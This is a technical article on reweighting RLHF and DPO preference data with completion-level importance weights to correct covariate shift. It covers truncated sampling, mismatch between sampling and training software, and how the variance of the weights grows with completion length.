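# Reweighting and Filtering Preference Data to Correct Distribution Shift: The Variance of Completion-Level Likelihood Ratios

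## Preference data and the policy that produced it

Preference data record which of two or more replies, written by a language model to the same prompt, a person or another model judged better. Developers use these comparisons to train chatbots towards the replies people like, and to judge whether the training worked. The replies come from particular models with particular settings, but developers often use the comparisons to train or judge a different model, whose replies may look little like the ones people compared. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch a distribution shift. An old remedy is to weight each example according to how common it would be in the data one actually needs. This is hard to do for long texts, partly because of how a language model assigns probabilities.

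### The probability of a completion

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The whole reply is a *completion*, written $y$, to a prompt $x$. If the completion has $T$ tokens, its probability is a product:

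$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. Take the prompt "Why do cats purr?" and suppose the model gives "Cats" a probability of 0.4 as the first word, "purr" 0.9 after that, and "when" 0.3 after that. The three words together have probability 0.108. A completion of a hundred tokens at 0.7 each has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. No single long completion is likely, so the informative quantity is how much likelier one model makes it than another.

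In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are completions, and its sampling settings are part of the policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) divided the model's raw scores by a temperature of 0.7 for their style tasks before turning them into probabilities, which shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens. The same network at temperature 1 is a different policy. The *behaviour policy*, $\mu$, is the model and sampling settings that produced the completions in a dataset. The *target policy*, $\pi$, is the one on whose completions a developer wants the training loss to be correct.

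### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine completions per prompt, which gives between six and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the labels are noisy, and researchers usually model them probabilistically.

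That model is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each completion has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one completion beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%. A *reward model* is a network, usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, that estimates $r$. Developers fit it by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, where $y_w$ is the completion the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

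$$\mathcal{L}_\mu(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mu}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Most papers write this as an average over "the dataset". The subscript $\mu$ indicates that one particular policy generated the completions being averaged.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts $\pi$ to earn a high reward, minus a charge for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

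$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours completions that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would rarely write. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. At 10 nats, completions sampled from $\pi$ are, in geometric mean, about 22,000 times more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because the logarithm of a completion's probability is a sum over tokens, Ouyang and colleagues could apply the KL penalty token by token. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty, including the one relevant here, which is that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

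Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the penalized problem above,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over all possible completions, but it is the same for both completions in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. It cancels, which leaves a loss in the policy alone:

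$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mu}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The ratios in this formula define the reward. They don't correct the mismatch between old and new completions, because they don't change which pairs the average contains. Rafailov and colleagues also describe an "importance weight" in the gradient of the loss, but that factor measures how badly the policy's implied rewards misorder a pair, so it can be large even for a pair that $\pi$ would practically never write.

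### How the completions come apart

Suppose the prompt is again "Why do cats purr?", $\mu$ answers in 20 to 60 words, and the labellers tend to prefer the fuller answers. A reward model fitted to their choices scores longer answers higher, which is correct within that range.

When reinforcement learning starts, $\pi$ may be a copy of $\mu$, but each update pushes it towards longer answers, and before long it writes 500 words with headings, unlike anything the labellers compared. Ziegler and colleagues described this problem in 2019 and tested the obvious remedy, which is to keep collecting labels on the current policy's output and retrain the reward model during training (19 times, in their case). On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. The two policies did equally well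 at continuing a text in a positive tone, and on vivid description labellers preferred the policy with fresh labels only 52% of the time. The harm from using only the old labels evidently depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues suggest the reason may be that the style tasks needed very little data.

The mismatch can also exist before training begins because other models wrote the pairs, as when a developer downloads a public dataset of answers from someone else's chatbot. There may not even be a single $\mu$. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the original human-written references, and the human references have no behaviour policy with available probabilities. When the model behind a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend that DPO users first train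 a reference model to imitate the preferred completions. This brings $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ closer to the data but doesn't change the data.

A lab with a newer model may also want to reuse the comparisons it paid for last year. Many of the old cat answers contained a blunder, and the labels mostly record that people preferred the answer without it. The new model seldom blunders, so its developers need a way to choose between two sound answers, and few of the old pairs help with that.

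### Covariate shift, and what it excludes

In all three cases the same part of the data changes. The probability of seeing a given labelled comparison factors into

$$p(x)\;\cdot\;\mu(y_1\mid x)\,\mu(y_2\mid x)\;\cdot\;P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

Replacing $\mu$ with $\pi$ changes the middle factor but not the last one, which describes how people judge two given completions. This is *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the rule from input to label the same.

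More data doesn't generally solve this problem, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a reward model could represent human preferences exactly, enough data would make the mismatch harmless, since the true reward best predicts the labels whoever wrote the completions. A real reward model generally can't, so fitting it means choosing the best approximation, which depends on where the data lie. For example, a reward model might only be able to fit a straight line from length to quality. Fitted to answers of 20 to 60 words, the line slopes up. Fitted to answers of 20 to 600 words, where people's liking rises and then falls with length, it might slope down. More comparisons from $\mu$ only make the estimate of the first line more precise. They conclude that standard training may miss the optimal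 policy even with unlimited labels and updates, because after the first update the reward model is generally the best fit to the wrong distribution.

A change in the last factor is a different problem. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training but told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same two completions could get opposite labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that judgements vary with instructions, culture, expertise and fatigue, and lists the policy's drift towards unfamiliar outputs as a separate difficulty. The literature does not always make this distinction. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses "distribution shift" for a policy trained on one population's preferences and deployed to users with different ones.

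A ratio of completion probabilities cannot correct for a change in how labellers judge completions, because it depends only on how likely each model is to write a text. If the labeller followed an outdated instruction, reweighting the comparison leaves the outdated verdict unchanged. The ratio also cannot correct for a change in prompts. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, transfer English comparisons to Korean, Thai and Chinese, assuming that one true reward covers all four languages. The prompt distribution $p(x)$ changes there too, and their method works on the reward model's internal representations instead of weighting the comparisons.

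### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

The best-known symptom of the shift is *overoptimization*. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people would judge it levels off and then falls. Tracking this with human labels is expensive because it takes many labels at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as ground truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the completion it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

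With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

with separately fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient). Best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ completions and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. Its curve climbs to a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then descends. Gao and colleagues fitted the form on $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked it at up to 60,000, so the curve was a real prediction.

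They suspect that noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, because selecting high-scoring completions partly selects for lucky noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score would still rise. They suspect its fall comes mainly from completions outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, answer length may indicate quality in the training data but not outside it. If they are right, correcting the shift could remove much of the $\beta$ term and little else.

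The KL penalty helped less than its rationale suggests. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. This evidence suggests that a penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not make the reward model more accurate at any given distance.

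Collecting more labels from the original policy only slowly extends how far optimization can usefully move from that policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, all between completions from one fixed policy. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the KL budget at which the gain levels off by about 2.3 nats. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ fits far worse, at 57.1%.

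The gold set-up measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not any gap between the labels and what people actually want, a limitation acknowledged in the paper that introduced it. Because the set-up also holds the judge fixed, it isolates covariate shift and cannot test the effects of changed judgements.

The direct way to correct the shift is to collect new comparisons on the target policy's own completions. In theory, data closer to the policy can shrink the part of the error bound that comes from the shift, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows. In practice, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports DPO runs in which a model's own completions were not the more effective training data, and concludes that the diversity and quality of the pairs may matter more than the shift. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*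 (2025) treats the source of the completions as a setting to tune.

New labels also cost money and take time to collect, so Ackermann and colleagues keep the old pairs and multiply each one's loss by an importance weight. This weight is the new policy's probability of writing those two completions divided by the old policy's. The old comparisons can replace new ones only if the developer has the old policy's probability for every completion in the dataset and the weights don't vary too much.

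## The importance weight of a completion and of a pair

Fix a prompt $x$ and let $f(y)$ be any number that depends on the completion, such as its length or a model's loss on it. A developer wants the average of $f$ over the target policy's completions but has only completions from the behaviour policy. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ inside the sum turns one average into the other:

$$
\begin{aligned}
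\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] &= \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(x,y)\,f(y)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The ratio $w$ is the *importance weight*, and its logarithm $\ell$ is the log-likelihood ratio. Ackermann and colleagues take the identity, which is exact, from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift. Setting $f = 1$ shows that the weights must average one over $\mu$'s completions, which is useful for checking an implementation.

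Suppose "Why do cats purr?" had only three possible completions: a short one of 10 words, a medium one of 50 and a long one of 200. The behaviour policy $\mu$ generates them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target policy $\pi$ with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The weights $\pi/\mu$ are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. The average length under $\pi$ is $0.2\cdot10 + 0.3\cdot50 + 0.5\cdot200 = 117$ words, while the unweighted average under $\mu$ is 60. The weighted average under $\mu$ is $0.5\cdot0.4\cdot10 + 0.3\cdot1\cdot50 + 0.2\cdot2.5\cdot200 = 117$ words.

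### From one completion to a comparison

A comparison consists of a prompt, two completions and a label, so its weight is the ratio of the probabilities of all four together:

$$
\frac{p(x)\,\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)\,P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{p(x)\,\mu(y_1\mid x)\,\mu(y_2\mid x)\,P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\mu(y_1\mid x)\,\mu(y_2\mid x)} = w(x,y_1)\,w(x,y_2).
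$$

The prompt probability cancels because the developer wants the loss on the same prompts, and the label probability cancels because covariate shift leaves it unchanged. The second cancellation makes the method usable, since nobody knows the label probabilities, which the reward model is meant to estimate. The remaining factor, the *pair weight*, is the product of the two completions' weights and doesn't depend on which completion won.

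In the toy case, 100 comparisons from $\mu$ would contain these pairs on average:

| Pair | Comparisons from $\mu$ | Pair weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| short, medium | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |
| short, long | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| medium, long | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| short, short | 25 | 0.16 | 4 |
| medium, medium | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| long, long | 4 | 6.25 | 25 |

The last column also gives the number of each pair in 100 comparisons from $\pi$. If a reward model gets only the medium–long pairs backwards, its error rate is 12% on the old data but 30% on comparisons from $\pi$. Weighting the old data gives the correct 30%. Four comparisons carry a quarter of the total weight, and the weight is far more concentrated with real completions.

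The product form assumes that the dataset builder drew both completions independently from $\mu$ and kept every pair. Builders often keep only selected completions, however. Yang (2026) points out in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation on language-model behaviour, that filtering responses, or drawing several and keeping the best, changes their distribution. If a builder draws four completions and keeps the one with the highest score, a completion near the top of the scores becomes almost four times as common as under $\mu$, and one at the median becomes half as common ($4\cdot0.5^3$). A weight with $\mu$ in the denominator is wrong by those factors.

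### Two quantities that resemble the weight

The log ratio to the reference model in the DPO loss equals $\ell$ when that model also generated the dataset. But DPO uses the difference between the winner's and the loser's log ratios as a reward margin, whereas the logarithm of the pair weight is their sum, and the pair weight multiplies the whole loss.

Suppose training has made both completions in a pair 100 times less likely than they were under $\mu$. The DPO margin is zero, so DPO treats the pair as undecided and learns from it at full strength. But the pair weight is 1/10,000, because the new policy is 10,000 times less likely than $\mu$ to produce the pair. A developer can also choose a different $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the denominator in DPO, which defines a different reward, whereas the $\mu$ in the denominator of the importance weight is fixed by how the data was generated.

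The bare probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ also resembles the importance weight, and weighted preference optimization, a variant of DPO, uses it as the weight. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct, up to a constant, only if $\mu$ gave every completion the same probability. Otherwise the weighted data follow a distribution proportional to $\pi\cdot\mu$, so completions that were likely under $\mu$ still count for too much. In the toy case, weighting by bare probabilities and dividing by their total gives an estimate of 21% for the reward model's error rate, about halfway between the unweighted 12% and the correct 30%. Ackermann and colleagues consider the bare probability a reasonable choice for a developer who has no access to $\mu$.

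### Completions the old sampler could not write

The identity fails if $\pi$ can produce a completion that $\mu$ cannot. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models avoid this problem because they end in a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities above zero. This holds for the network and for plain sampling from it, but not for two common sampling settings. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens at each step. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains that tokens outside the top-p set have a behaviour probability of exactly zero, so the ratio may not exist.

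This produces no error message, because the dataset contains only completions that $\mu$ wrote. Suppose truncated sampling had removed the long answer from the toy case, leaving $\mu$ with probabilities 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The remaining weights, 0.32 and 0.8, average 0.5 instead of one because half of what $\pi$ writes is missing. The reward model that ranks medium–long pairs in the wrong order now shows no errors, and reweighting can't change that because the dataset has no such pairs.

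The missing share can be very large for long completions even when truncation removes little probability at each step. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, used top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95 on a 2-billion-parameter model, and the kept tokens held 99% of the probability on average. If they held 99% at every step, only 0.7% of the untruncated model's 500-token completions would consist entirely of kept tokens.

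If $S$ is the set of kept tokens, with total probability $\pi(S)$, the truncated sampler gives each kept token $v$ the probability $\pi(v)/\pi(S)$. When the target is the same network without truncation, the ratio for every sampled token is therefore $\pi(S)$. All the kept tokens at a given step get the same factor, so the ratio can't restore the tokens that truncation removed. In reinforcement-learning runs, Wang and colleagues found that correcting with exact token ratios left 98% of the drift that truncation caused in the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are.

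A developer collecting new data can switch truncation off, as the experiments in *Stale but Stable* did. With an old dataset, the remaining option is to restrict $\pi$ to $\mu$'s token sets by setting the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The loss is then correct for the restricted $\pi$. This may be acceptable if the missing tokens were mostly junk.

Truncating the target by its own rule creates the opposite problem. If users will see completions drawn from $\pi$ with top-p sampling, a single token outside $\pi$'s top-p set gives the whole completion a weight of zero, however good the rest is.

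### Temperature and what the logs record

Temperature changes the probabilities but leaves every token possible, so exact ratios can correct for it. Wang and colleagues write the sampler as $\mu \propto \pi^{1/T}$, applied token by token. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 0.96 and 0.04. For a target at temperature 1, the ratios are then 0.94 for the likely token and 2.4 for the unlikely one.

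Suppose a completion has 100 such positions. If it contains four unlikely tokens, which is typical at this temperature, its weight is about 0.08. If it contains ten, its weight is about 23. A developer who forgot the temperature and scored both policies at temperature 1 would give both completions a weight of 1, because the two policies use the same network.

Saved log probabilities can contain the same mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by default returns log probabilities from before truncation. With those values in the denominator, the computed ratio between a network and its own truncated sampler is one. The safe practice is to save each token's log probability under the distribution the program sampled from.

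Outsiders often can't reconstruct the settings either. Wang and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning software and 123 technical reports and public recipes, and found 55 entries that disclosed the sampler used in training.

### Two programs, one set of weights

Even with the right settings, the program that samples text and the program that trains the model disagree slightly about the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a separate mismatch, present even before training changes the policy. It arises because computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. The order depends on the software, the hardware and even which other requests the program is handling at the same time. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) sampled from a 7-billion-parameter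 model in vLLM, using the 16-bit format BF16, and scored the same tokens with another program at 32 bits. The ratio of the two probabilities should have been one for every token, but it was off by more than 0.05 for 11.5% of them.

Such errors matter more for whole completions than for single tokens, because a completion's log ratio includes the sum of its tokens' errors. *Relax* (2026) reports an absolute difference of 0.0122 between training and sampling log probabilities for a 4-billion-parameter model in BF16. If every token in a 500-token completion were off by that much, with random signs, the total error would be roughly 0.27 and the weight would be off by a factor of about 1.3. If all the errors had the same sign, the total would be 6.1 and the factor about 450.

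Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on whole responses in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They sampled 32 answers to each of a set of competition maths questions, then scored the answers with the same weights in the training software. They sampled at temperature 1 and without top-p so that the probabilities from the sampling and training software would be comparable. In BF16, the mismatch in the log ratio grew with response length. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds eight times more finely than BF16.

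Qi and colleagues go further and call rounding the root cause of instability in reinforcement learning for language models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes this, reporting an FP16 run that collapsed much as the BF16 runs had. That collapse doesn't contradict the measurement that finer rounding gives more accurate ratios, because the dispute is about what makes training collapse.

The errors are easy to spot when the target is the untruncated version of a top-k sampler. The exact token ratio is then the total probability of the k kept tokens and can't exceed one, as *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Any larger value comes from disagreement between the programs, and that paper's method caps such values at two. For an old preference dataset, a developer who still has $\mu$'s weights can score both models with the same program at the same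 precision. Errors common to both models should then cancel in the ratio, though networks with different weights won't round identically.

### When nobody recorded the behaviour policy

If a dataset pools completions from several models and those models are available, the developer can still compute the probabilities that the weights need. When the dataset names the model behind each completion, the developer can divide by that model's probability. Dividing by the average probability over all the models in the pool, weighted by how many completions each contributed, is also correct and usually safer. Suppose a completion has a probability of 0.001 under the model that generated it and 0.1 under both the target and a second model that contributed half the pool. The first method gives it a weight of 100 and the second a weight of about 2. For pairs, the average has to run over the combinations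 of models that the dataset compared. If a dataset always compares model A with model B, it contains no A–A pairs, so the product of two single-completion averages would be wrong.

With human-written text, the simplest remedy is to drop the comparisons that contain it, which costs data but leaves the other weights intact.

The alternative is to fit a language model $\hat\mu$ to the completions and divide by its probabilities. This adds an error of $\log\mu - \log\hat\mu$ to each log ratio. On fresh completions from $\mu$, the error averages $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)$, which is never negative, so the estimated log weights are too high on average. A very good fit might have an average error of 0.01 nats per token. At that rate, a 100-token completion would get a weight about 2.7 times too large, and a 500-token completion one about 150 times too large. Rescaling all the weights by a constant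 doesn't help, because the error grows with length, so the reweighted dataset is tilted towards long answers for reasons unrelated to $\pi$.

On the completions used for fitting, the error can be in the opposite direction, since a model that has memorized them gives them too much probability. Fitting on one part of the data and computing weights on another is therefore better. The fitting data should also include the losing completions. The reference model that Rafailov and colleagues suggest for public datasets is fitted only to the preferred completions, so it approximates the distribution of winners rather than $\mu$.

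A classifier avoids modelling $\mu$ altogether. The developer samples new completions from $\pi$ for the same prompts, which requires no labels, mixes them with an equal number from the dataset, and trains the classifier to estimate the probability $c(x,y)$ that a completion came from $\pi$. For a perfect classifier,

$$
c(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)+\mu(y\mid x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x,y) = \frac{c(x,y)}{1-c(x,y)}.
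$$

In the original toy case, a long answer comes from $\pi$ with probability $0.5/0.7$, or 71%, so the odds are 2.5, which is the correct weight. The classifier method works even for human-written text. It works worst when the two policies differ a lot, which is when a developer most wants the correction. If the new model puts headings in nearly every answer and the old one never did, the classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly by headings alone, and every completion in the dataset gets a $c$ close to zero. Estimating $c$ as 0.01 when it should be 0.001 hardly affects the classifier's accuracy, but it makes the weight about ten times too large.

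## Why the weights become unstable as completions get longer

The weights can be unusable even when the probabilities from both models are exact. They must average one over $\mu$'s completions, but nearly all of them can be close to zero while a few are very large. Long completions produce this pattern because each weight is a product with one factor per token.

Statisticians measure the damage with the *effective sample size*. Suppose $n$ examples have independent losses with variance $\sigma^2$, and weights $w_i$ unrelated to those losses. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives

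$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when all the weights are equal and falls to about 1 when a single weight dominates. In the toy case with three answers about cats, the pair weights of 100 comparisons add up to 100 and their squares to about 266, so the comparisons are worth about $100^2/266 \approx 38$ unweighted ones.

In a large dataset, the usable share, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$, approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$. The two completions in a pair are independent, so the second moment of the pair weight is the square of the second moment of a single completion's weight. The usable share in the toy case is therefore 61% for single completions but only 38% for pairs.

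### From token ratios to the variance of a weight

The log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per token:

$$\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the terms have standard deviation $s$ and are roughly independent, $\ell$ has variance $v = T s^2$. For example, if every position offers two tokens, which $\mu$ picks with probability 50% each and $\pi$ with 55% and 45%, the token ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. Their logarithms are 0.095 and −0.105, so $s$ is about 0.1. A reader who saw only a few sentences from each model would struggle to tell them apart.

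A sum of hundreds of such terms is approximately normal. Its mean follows from the rule that the weights average one. For a normal variable with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of $e^\ell$ is $e^{m+v/2}$, so $m$ must be $-v/2$. Under $\pi$, each value of $\ell$ is $e^\ell$ times as common as under $\mu$. Multiplying a normal curve by $e^\ell$ moves its centre up by $v$ and leaves its width alone, so the mean under $\pi$ is $+v/2$. Therefore

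$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell] = \frac{v}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{2\ell}] = e^{-v+2v} = e^{v}.$$

The usable share of the sample is $e^{-v}$ for single completions and $e^{-2v}$ for pairs. With $s = 0.1$:

| Tokens per completion | $v$ | Median weight of a completion | Usable share of completions | Usable share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.61 | 37% | 14% |
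| 200 | 2 | 0.37 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.7% | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% |

When completions are 500 tokens long, a weighted estimate from 63,000 pairs has about the same variance as an unweighted estimate from 3 pairs. About 49 of the 63,000 pairs carry half of the total weight.

The usable share of pairs depends on $T$ and $s$ only through $v$, so halving $s$ allows completions four times as long with the same usable share. A developer who already logs the KL divergence from $\mu$ can calculate this share as $e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$ without estimating $s$. A divergence of one nat per completion leaves 1.8% of the pairs usable.

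Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that even the small disagreements between sampling and training programs can make the weights span several orders of magnitude on long agentic traces, which record a model working through many steps with tools.

### Where the normal model goes wrong

The most obvious simplification is treating tokens as independent. If positive terms tend to follow positive terms, the variance of the sum exceeds $Ts^2$ and the usable share is smaller than the table shows, whereas the share is larger if the terms tend to cancel.

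Sampling from $\mu$ keeps both effects fairly small, however. After any prefix, the expected value of the next term is minus the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, or about −0.005 when $s$ is 0.1. Each term's deviation from this expected value averages zero whatever tokens came before, so deviations at different positions are uncorrelated. The terms can therefore be correlated only through their expected values, which are small.

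The size of the disagreement between two models persists from token to token. They may agree on stock phrases and differ throughout a block of code, so some completions accumulate much more variance than others. Differences in length have the same effect. Suppose half the prompts call for answers of 100 tokens and half for answers of 900. The average length is 500 and the average $v$ is 5, but the long answers dominate the average of $e^v$, which is about 4,050 instead of the 148 it would be if every answer had 500 tokens. The usable share of completions is then 0.025% instead of 0.7%.

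$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ depends on the far right tail of the distribution of $\ell$, where a normal curve may fit poorly even if it fits the middle well. If $\mu$ gives a token a probability of 0.001 and $\pi$ gives it 0.5, that one token multiplies the weight by 500. A few such tokens make the right tail heavier than a normal curve's and the usable share smaller.

A heavy left tail in the log weights makes the normal formula, $e^{-v}$, too pessimistic. Suppose half of the old cat answers contain a blunder that the new model makes 1,000 times less often, and the other half are about twice as likely as before. The weights are then 0.001 and 1.999, so the half without the blunder remains usable. But the log weights are −6.9 and 0.7, with a variance of 14.4, so the formula gives a usable fraction of $e^{-14.4}$, which is less than one in a million. Before using the formula with a measured variance,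 a developer should check that the variance doesn't come mainly from completions with weights near zero.

### A bound that doesn't need the normal curve

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Mismatch*, prove a bound on the second moment without assuming normality or independence. They needed it for a training method that compares a policy with a slightly perturbed copy of itself. Suppose that after every possible prefix

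$$\sum_{y_t}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^2}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} \le \rho.$$

This sum is the average squared ratio of the next token. Fix everything except the last token, and the last token's squared ratio averages at most $\rho$. That leaves the same problem with $T-1$ tokens, and repeating the step $T$ times gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] \le \rho^{T}.$$

With the two-token choice from before, the sum is $0.55^2/0.5 + 0.45^2/0.5 = 1.01$ at every position. The bound is exact here, and $1.01^{500}$ is about 145, close to the normal model's value of 148.

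An upper limit on the second moment doesn't prove that it must grow exponentially, and Chen and colleagues claim only that it *can*. But by the same argument, if the sum is at least some $\rho' > 1$ after every prefix, the second moment is at least $\rho'^{\,T}$, so it does grow exponentially. Growth stops only where the two next-token distributions are the same, for example after the opening if training changed only how answers open.

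In some experiments, researchers got better results by dropping the correction. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question, read a critique and write a second answer, then trained it to produce the second answer without the critique. The behaviour and target policies were the same network with different prompts, and an importance weight can correct for the difference. Song and colleagues explain that even a moderate shift compounds over tokens into heavy-tailed weights. Training without weights was more stable and ended with better results than training with full or clipped weights. They applied the ratios token by token, so they didn't test the whole-completion product, which would, if anything, have had a higher variance.

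### How many comparisons are enough

As *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains, importance sampling is accurate for bounded quantities if the number of examples is much larger than the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$. This second moment is one plus the chi-square divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. To meet the condition with 500-token completions, a dataset must contain many times $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) pairs.

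Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a milder requirement. Roughly $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ examples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the log weight doesn't vary much under the target distribution. A pair has twice the KL divergence of a single completion, so at 500 tokens it has 5 nats, which requires about $e^5 \approx 148$ examples.

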